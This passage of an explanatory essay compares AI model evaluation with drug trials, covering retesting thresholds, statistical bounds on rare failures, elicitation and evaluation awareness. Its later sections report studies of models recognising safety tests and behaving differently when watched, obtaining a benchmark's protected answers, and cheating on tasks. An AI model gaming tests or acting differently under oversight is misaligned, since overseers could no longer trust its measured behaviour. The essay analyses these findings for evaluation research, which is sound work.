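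Success with creams would not justify letting the same system prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The model, the patients and the diagnosis could all be the same, but a mistake would do far more harm. If the model were replaced instead, the list would stay the same, but the results from the first 500 patients would be for a different model. A cautious regulator would return to the first stage in either case.

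### When a successor needs full testing

Each time developers train a new model, they have to decide how much of the evidence about the previous one still applies. Their safety frameworks, the policies in which they commit to test for dangerous capabilities, contain rules for this. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2024 and 2025 versions described below are examples of the reasoning and may no longer be in force.

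Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) begins with a quick assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one comprehensively tested. It is if its effective compute is at least four times as large, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A model below both limits needs no further testing, though a senior official can order it anyway.

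Comparing each model with the last one that was fully tested is a good rule, for the same reason that a device company should keep its original baseline. The limits on how much a model can change before it is retested are less well supported. Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's rule was stricter about compute and looser about time. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much fine-tuning and elicitation had improved. Neither company showed that a particular dangerous ability could not emerge between tests.

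OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) relies more on judgement. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as smaller updates that prove unexpectedly more capable. It also applies when OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This is closer to the FDA's view that a new use can require new evidence even when the technology stays the same. But OpenAI can identify an unexpected improvement only by testing for it, so it needs automated tests that are practical to run on every update.

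The nearest equivalent to "minimal differences" is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities, and have no known difference likely to increase the risk. The developer can then omit some work, including tests by independent outside evaluators.

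That comparison is informative only if it includes enough tasks. A small test will often show no significant difference between two models that are quite different. Suppose both models succeed on about half of the tasks, and their results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.7. If the models are equal, an evaluator would need about 1,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of three percentage points. With 100 tasks, the smallest increase the evaluator could rule out with the same reliability would be about ten points.

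### The cyber range results

An earlier model's test results can quickly become misleading. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models compromised the simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. An evaluator who relied on the earlier model's failures would have concluded that OpenAI's models could not carry out this kind of attack.

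The result is weaker evidence about real attacks than about the gap between models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. That error may have made success easier, and if GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same access, the error caused part of the gap. But the network was hardened and contained no deliberately planted way in. The institute concluded that the results support the "Critical" cyber rating, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for both models.

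A model can go from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding without an equally abrupt change in ability. Suppose a model must complete all 20 steps of an attack. If it completes each step 80% of the time, it will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 82%. This calculation is rough because real agents can retry a failed step, but it explains why a modest improvement on short tests can accompany a huge one on a long task. Evaluators who record how far a failing model gets will have more warning of such a jump than those who record only whether it finished.

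OpenAI's 2025 framework would have required testing GPT-6 Astra before its release because it was a new frontier model, so these results don't show that developers' retesting rules failed. They do show that it is safer to apply evidence of danger to a successor than evidence of safety. A developer that assumed GPT-6.2 Astra could do whatever GPT-6 Astra could do would have been right about this network. It could have applied the stricter protections immediately and used its testing time to look for new abilities. The FDA treated Sarepta's vector similarly when it revoked the designation after deaths in more than one programme.

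A developer can also reuse a test, even when it can't reuse the old results. The institute could compare three models because it already had a network to test them on. But when two models succeed in every completed run, the institute can no longer use that network to tell whether the next model is more capable, and will need a harder network.

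## Can tests of listed uses say anything about uses nobody listed?

A basket trial covers a finite list of diseases, and a doctor can check whether a patient's disease is on it. A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer also can't draw a random sample of uses before release, because customers invent uses once they see what the model can do. Records of how people used an earlier model help, but they leave out whatever that model was too weak to do.

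Suppose a developer tests a model on summarising tenancy agreements and it does well. The developer might want to draw any of these conclusions:

| The model will also do well on | Example | What would justify the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of the tested use | Other tenancy agreements | The test cases are a random sample of the agreements people will submit |
| An untested but similar use | Employment contracts | Both uses make the same demands on the model, and models that meet those demands in one use also meet them in the other |
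| An unforeseen use | Bargaining with a landlord's own AI system | A well-tested theory of what the model can do in general |

Nobody has such a theory for current models. For unforeseen uses, a developer can only restrict what people do with the model or monitor for problems after release. Evidence can support the other two conclusions, although even the easiest one is weaker than it looks when failures are rare.

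### How many failures can a perfect score hide?

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail about 3 times in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that would be about 300,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

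The formula also applies to drug side effects. If none of 10,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 30 of the next 100,000 people to take the drug would have liver failure. The ratio of uses to tests is far higher for AI models, since companies already process billions of queries a day.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the developer never tested, such as questions in a rare dialect, and the model fails on 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, above the upper bound. Running more of the same tests would never reveal this. The evaluator must also recognise each failure. If graders notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

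### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

An evaluator can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still get a dangerous answer on one attempt in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call that chance the query's elicitation probability. They can measure it by repeating the query or, for a specific answer, by calculating it from the probability the model assigns to each word.

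Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it grows with n in a regular way:

−log₁₀ Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the left side by the same proportion.

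Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The left side has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, so the next two values are 2.25 and about 1.69. The evaluator would forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries gets a dangerous answer 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 gets one 2% of the time. Somebody who repeated that last query would probably get a dangerous answer within 35 attempts, even though no query in the original test of 1,000 looked alarming.

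Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

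The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The largest errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, so they matter less for a single query than for a model that answers billions.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation, but a billion real queries is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt when an approach fails. The evaluator also has to name a behaviour before measuring how likely it is. The method can therefore extend what a test shows about a listed danger, but it can't be used to find dangers that nobody listed.

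### Predicting performance on a similar use

An evaluator needs to know what each task demands to judge a model on employment contracts from its work on tenancy agreements. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating questions, from 0 to 5 or more, on demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding other people's beliefs. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers used the ratings to estimate the abilities of 15 models on the same scales.

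In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. An average score isn't enough to make this kind of prediction. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from that figure whether it will solve a particular easy or hard problem from the same competition.

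Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the demand ratings. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used only the question text, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. Demand ratings are therefore a promising stand-in for the shared mutation in a basket trial, because an evaluator can rate a new task before running any model on it. But the evidence comes from benchmark questions and older models, and they leave interactive, real-world tests for later. An evaluator also needs examples of a task to rate its demands, so the method can't cover uses nobody has thought of.

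### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Developers often describe benchmark results in terms of broad abilities such as "reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. If a model can do well on a reasoning benchmark mostly from memory, a good score gives a customer little evidence about how the model will handle new problems that require reasoning.

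In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and those may be better or worse.

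One of its examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam is a poor guide to how it will handle the awkward numbers in real accounts, although both tasks count as "mathematics".

Evaluators can check construct validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another, which is convergent validity, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest model for this is

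Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on test i, ξ is the underlying ability, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test reflects the ability. If ability and scores are all scaled to have a variance of 1, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two mathematics tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

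A correlation between mathematics tests is good evidence of a mathematical ability only if those tests correlate less strongly with other kinds of tests, such as reading tests. For AI models, this weaker correlation is harder to find than the first, because a common factor already links scores on most benchmarks.

### Benchmark scores and paid work

A more direct check is to give models jobs that people have already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three human judges compared each AI result with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were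 basic, including corrupt files and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that result beside scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and OSWorld, a test of operating a computer:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | OSWorld 2.1 (partial set) |
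|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 74.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 65.6% | 83.5% |

The lower scores on paid work alone don't prove that the other benchmarks are invalid, because a whole project is harder than a single question. The differences between models are more informative. Fable 5.2 is two points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld, but it completes almost twice as many freelance projects. With about 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable's success rate is roughly 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the gap. A customer who compared the two models on computer use alone would have badly underestimated the difference in freelance work.

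Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise since 2025. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% under those conditions.

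The update also casts doubt on using the time a project takes people to predict how AI models will do on new projects. Success rates on the index did not fall as freelance projects got longer, and if anything they rose slightly, whereas in programming, models tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer. Current models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

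The Remote Labor Index also comes closest to having a sampling frame for uses, since it starts from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded several kinds of work, including work that needs physical presence, conversation with a client, or a team. They considered 43 categories eligible, and 23 appear in the final set. As they acknowledge, a model that completed every project could still do worse than people at the work they left out. The categories also describe what clients have paid people to do, so they can't include uses that will exist only because AI makes them cheap.

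### Examining a model as if it were a doctor

An evaluator could test general competence instead of sampling uses. Medical students pass exams that cover a small fraction of the cases they will meet, then practise under supervision. The exam-like assessment in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper follows the same pattern, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test with a representative sample, the agency's usual method.

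Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argue in an article that testing every possible interaction before approval is infeasible, and they want oversight that resembles doctors' training and certification, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal to license AI, with "AI national board examinations" followed by a supervised pilot.

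Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five dimensions of competence in the FDA's version: clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalizability, which includes performing well across patient groups. According to Innolitics, the agency divides the testing into ten elements, one of which covers devices that take actions. An examiner might check whether a chatbot notices an emergency as a conversation develops, and would also fail a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department. Another test might check whether the chatbot gives the same advice when a patient rewords a question.

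After the exam, the company would confirm the results under clinical conditions. It could run the device on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its output hidden, or test it with actors playing patients. Clinicians could also judge its work on real cases, and some devices would need a prospective study. This second stage would catch some problems that a written exam misses, such as a patient leaving out a symptom.

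For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. This gives the company a definite standard, which most AI benchmarks lack. The agency asks whether to compare the device with generalists or specialists. If doctors will use the device, the company may need to test the doctor and device together.

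Equal error rates can have different consequences. Suppose a median clinician misses a diagnosis in 1% of patients, more or less at random, while a device misses it in every patient with one unusual form of the disease, who also make up 1%. A second doctor will probably catch the clinician's mistake, but consulting the device again will produce the same wrong answer. An exam should therefore look for groups of patients on whom the device fails consistently, even if its average error rate matches a doctor's.

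The FDA has not settled how many cases such an exam should include. Both Innolitics and Lenz note that the agency asks for advice on sample sizes. The formula for rare failures gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If a device made no dangerous mistakes in 300 simulated consultations, its true rate of such mistakes could still be 1%.

The approach also depends on a stated use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The FDA would choose the elements of each exam according to the device's intended use and risk. A developer that wanted to certify a model for every use would have to decide which competences matter without that guidance.

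### Why exams work for people

An exam can be short because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who answers difficult questions about heart disease has usually spent years in medical school, where they also learned to take a patient's history and to ask for help, so the examiner doesn't need to test every skill. If abilities go together differently in AI models, the same score justifies fewer conclusions about what a model can do outside the test.

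In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand ideas in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions reveal the mistake. An exam designed around human mistakes is a valid test of a model's understanding if the model misunderstands ideas in the same ways people do.

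Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples (random guessing would misclassify 50%) and failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

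These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may make far fewer such mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, but students who have memorised a definition often can't use the concept. So the study gives better evidence that a correct definition was a poor test of those models than it does that people would have done much better.

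Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, measurement invariance, in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. A test meets this standard if people and models with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores. In the equation for construct validity, this requires the constants, loadings and noise to be the same for both groups. Researchers can estimate these values for each group and compare them.

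Suppose that in doctors, medical knowledge and knowing when to call for help both reflect one general clinical ability, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. Their correlation is then 0.56. An examiner who sees a high knowledge score has good reason to expect sound judgement about emergencies. If the second loading is only 0.1 among AI models, the correlation falls to 0.08. The examiner would then learn almost nothing from a model's knowledge score about whether the model will send a patient with chest pain to hospital.

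Tests of attitudes seem to have similar problems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists developed for people, and concludes that these tests, in their original form, may not be applicable to language models. A company might release a model because of its low sexism score on such a questionnaire, even though the model treats men and women differently in real tasks.

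A measuring tool can also become inaccurate when it is used on newer AI models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on four earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, whereas human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The judge couldn't reliably open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it remained useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether one was good enough.

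These objections are weaker against the FDA's exam than against treating a chatbot as a doctor because it passed a medical licensing test. The agency would test safety behaviour directly instead of inferring it from knowledge, and would follow the exam with clinical evidence. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) similarly calls for each medical benchmark to come with explicit claims that hospitals then check. With enough such checks, researchers could learn which exam results predict good performance in clinics, but they would still have little evidence about what those results imply outside medicine.

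### Starting from the harms

A developer can list the worst outcomes instead of every use, work out what somebody would need the model to do to cause each one, and test whether the model can do it. Anthropic, for example, says Fable 5.2's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough that people could misuse them for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons.

Each harm can then be a substudy with its own estimand, participants, control group and threshold. The laboratory trial of help with reconstructing a virus could be one substudy, and a test of help with attacks on computer networks would be another. A good result in one would not offset a bad result in the other. The developer also doesn't need to know how many people will ask for recipes or legal advice, because those requests don't affect whether the model can help with an attack.

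Testing listed uses is the better starting point for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Severe harms are few enough to list, and a single successful misuse could be disastrous, so it makes sense to spend most of the testing budget on them. But even a careful test covers only the routes its designers considered. If evaluators test whether a model can help people make a known pathogen, they may miss its ability to help with an unfamiliar one.

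Safeguards can cover some of those missing routes. Anthropic's safeguards flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity and send them to less capable models. Someone with an unforeseen plan for a biological attack would probably still have to ask about biology, so the safeguard might work even though nobody had tested that plan. But it also affects legitimate researchers, who can apply for adjusted access through separate Anthropic programmes. Anthropic has also changed its biology safeguards for an earlier model to reduce false alarms.

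Tests of listed harms don't cover harms outside the list, however many tests the developer runs. A developer that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks would learn nothing about whether its model gives poor advice to people in debt or rejects qualified job applicants. No single mistake like these is a catastrophe, but a model used a billion times can make the same mistake very often.

Drug researchers choose a trial's main endpoint in advance, but they also record any health problems patients have during the trial, including ones nobody predicted. AI evaluators could do the same in every substudy by asking participants to report anything worrying and having reviewers read a random sample of conversations. This would reveal some unlisted harms before release, but it would miss any that appear only when many people use the model at once, such as thousands of investors receiving the same advice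 and selling on the same day.

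## What if the model changes after testing, or behaves differently when tested?

Drug trials rely on three assumptions that can't safely be made about a general-purpose model. The first is that the product stays the same after testing. Patients who take an approved drug get essentially the same tablet as the patients in its trial, but people find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The second is that the average effect is the main thing to measure. That is mainly what doctors want to know about a drug, whereas safety evaluators want to know the most a model can do. The third is that the product works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, as a tablet does. Many models can distinguish a test from real use.

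### Improvements made after testing

A model can become more capable while its weights stay the same. Users can connect it to a web browser, write better instructions, or let it work on a problem for longer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys these "post-training enhancements" along with fine-tuning, which changes the weights but typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper compares enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation the developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

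Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training computation. Then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained / 10)

A tool that adds 7 points is equivalent to a fivefold increase, and one that adds 13 points to a twentyfold increase. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

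Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing of a new model after a fourfold increase in effective compute. By that standard, a single enhancement could justify testing an old model again. But the survey is three years old and included no new experiments. Different enhancements also help with different tasks, so a large gain in web research doesn't imply a large gain in chemistry.

Later evidence is more scattered. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. A recent OpenAI experiment measured the effect of giving the same model more information and access. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 imitate the responses that software tools would give to a coding agent, and a second AI judge tried to pick out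 the real record from each pair. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the original conversation, the code, a database of past responses and read-only network access.

Users can also make repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer. This helps only if the user can tell which answer is correct. A programmer can often test a program in seconds, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out whether they work, so repeated attempts help much less with laboratory work.

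Developers can allow for later gains with a safety margin. Drug companies usually start the first trial in people at no more than a tenth of the highest dose that did no harm in animals, after adjusting for body size. An AI developer could similarly tighten its protections before a model reaches a dangerous score. On the scale above, a developer expecting enhancements worth a fivefold increase would set its threshold 7 points lower, and one expecting a twentyfold increase would set it 13 points lower. The survey is good evidence for leaving a substantial margin, but developers can't use it to determine how large the margin should be for a particular hazard.

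A margin is easier to set for each step of a long task than for the whole task, because a modest gain at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, as with the attacks on the cyber range.

### The most a model can be brought to do

The usual estimand in a drug trial is an average effect:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and E is the average over all patients. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants a maximum instead. If S(e) is the model's long-run success rate on a hazardous task with elicitation method e, the estimand is

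M = max S(e), over every method e that a plausible attacker could use

The evaluator can try only some of these methods, and the best one tried may fall well short of M. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator failed to bring it out.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator tries three methods with true success rates of 5%, 8% and 12%, while an untried method would succeed 40% of the time. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the best of the three is roughly 6% to 18%. With 10,000 tasks it narrows to between 11.4% and 12.6%, but the evaluator still has no estimate for the method that would succeed 40% of the time. The evaluator would have learned more by spending the money on a fourth method.

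Luck can also make the best method look better than it is, as it does for the best of ten model variants. Running that method again on new tasks removes this error, but doesn't show how well untried methods would work.

The maximum is undefined until the evaluator specifies the attacker. A person with a chatbot subscription and a free weekend can do less than a team with the model's weights and a year of funding. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one test configuration unless it also describes the elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it worries about, including by fine-tuning the model for the ability under test. The review scores that commitment 75% on this criterion and asks for more detail, such as the resources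 the developer assumes attackers have and the amount of computation it uses for fine-tuning.

Testing a fine-tuned version is a good way to get closer to the model's maximum performance, because many attackers who obtain the weights can afford to fine-tune them. It also gives some protection to a developer whose customers can fine-tune the model. But the developer can test only a few versions, so even the highest score is a lower limit on what someone else might achieve.

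Averages can also hide unusually capable users. Suppose one novice in 100 could use a model to complete a hazardous procedure. A study that gave the model to 77 people, as the laboratory trial did, would have a 54% chance of including at least one such person. If one did take part and succeeded, the group's success rate would rise by only 1.3 percentage points, too little for an ordinary significance test to detect.

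### Why a dose is easier to find

Drug researchers also look for limits, but they know to vary the dose. In a common design for early cancer trials, they start by giving three patients a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, they move to the next higher dose. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, they stop raising the dose. Researchers following this rule would move past a dose 91% of the time if its true rate of severe side effects were 10%, but only 17% of the time if the rate were 50%.

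Such a crude rule can work because the doses have a known order and harm usually rises with dose. Researchers can also test above the dose they intend to sell and so learn how much room for error a patient has.

Some parts of elicitation, such as the number of attempts or the computation spent on each answer, resemble a dose. An evaluator can increase these step by step and plot the success rate. If the rate rises from 10% to 14% to 18% as the computation doubles twice, the evaluator has no reason to think 18% is the limit. If it stays at 18% through several more doublings, adding computation may no longer help. But a new tool could raise the rate again, and evaluators have no scale for tools that nobody has built. Dose-finding methods can therefore help evaluators explore a known technique, but they can't show that evaluators have found the model's maximum success rate.

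### Can models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model records of conversations and asking whether each came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 records. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

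These scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 records, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families they tested, the newest model did best.

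Such measurements can easily go wrong. Li and colleagues found that the best questions for one model could work badly on another, and that a fixed set underestimated some models by up to 0.08. The result also depended on which AI had taken part in the real conversations, because every model tested in this part of the study tended to rate conversations with Claude as more realistic. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test is itself a sign of a test. AUROC partly avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the records, which doesn't change if the question makes them all seem more test-like by the same amount.

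A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues compared three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. For the other two, automated monitors checked the model's reasoning, one for signs that it suspected an alignment test and the other for signs that it was thinking about how people would grade or oversee it.

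| Type of conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually testing the model informally or asking for help with a school assignment. Participants in an uplift study also work on assigned tasks, so their requests may not look like ordinary use even though they come from real people.

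*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

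### How recognition changes the results

A model that recognises a test could look safer, more dangerous or more capable than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models may refuse a harmful request when they detect a safety test, but may comply when they regard the situation as hypothetical. Recognising a test can also inflate capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained its protected answers.

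In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents using six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

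*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment on a newer model. When the researcher told Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, its rate of cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53% when it was told the same thing. The researcher calls the work very tentative. What the models were told also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters more than the fact of being tested.

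Developers have begun to publish measurements of test awareness, but these don't necessarily show its effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

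Not reporting whether awareness of being tested caused or prevented misbehaviour is a serious omission. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness influenced 43%. If awareness caused all the misbehaviour, the rate without it would be zero. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every transcript it influenced, the rate without it could be as high as 45%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't rule out either from the 43% figure alone.

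### Why blinding doesn't solve the problem

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug. This prevents their expectations from affecting the results. Patients may still behave differently because they are in a study, for example by taking their tablets more regularly, but this happens in both arms, so it largely cancels out when they are compared.

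An evaluator can also hide a model's identity from users and graders, which is worth doing for the same reason. But the model still receives the same requests and may recognise the test from them. In a study that compares people with and without AI, only one arm contains a model, so any change in the model's behaviour becomes part of the estimated uplift.

Comparing two models doesn't necessarily cancel the effect either, because newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of conversations they take for real and in 1% of those they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises half of the tests and the newer one recognises 90%, their measured rates are 5.5% and 1.9%. The newer model looks almost three times as safe, although both misbehave equally often when they take a conversation for real. To blind the model itself, evaluators would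 have to make tests that it can't distinguish from real use.

### More realistic tests

Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations that users had had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to check that reply for misbehaviour. With GPT-5.2, the detector classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real use.

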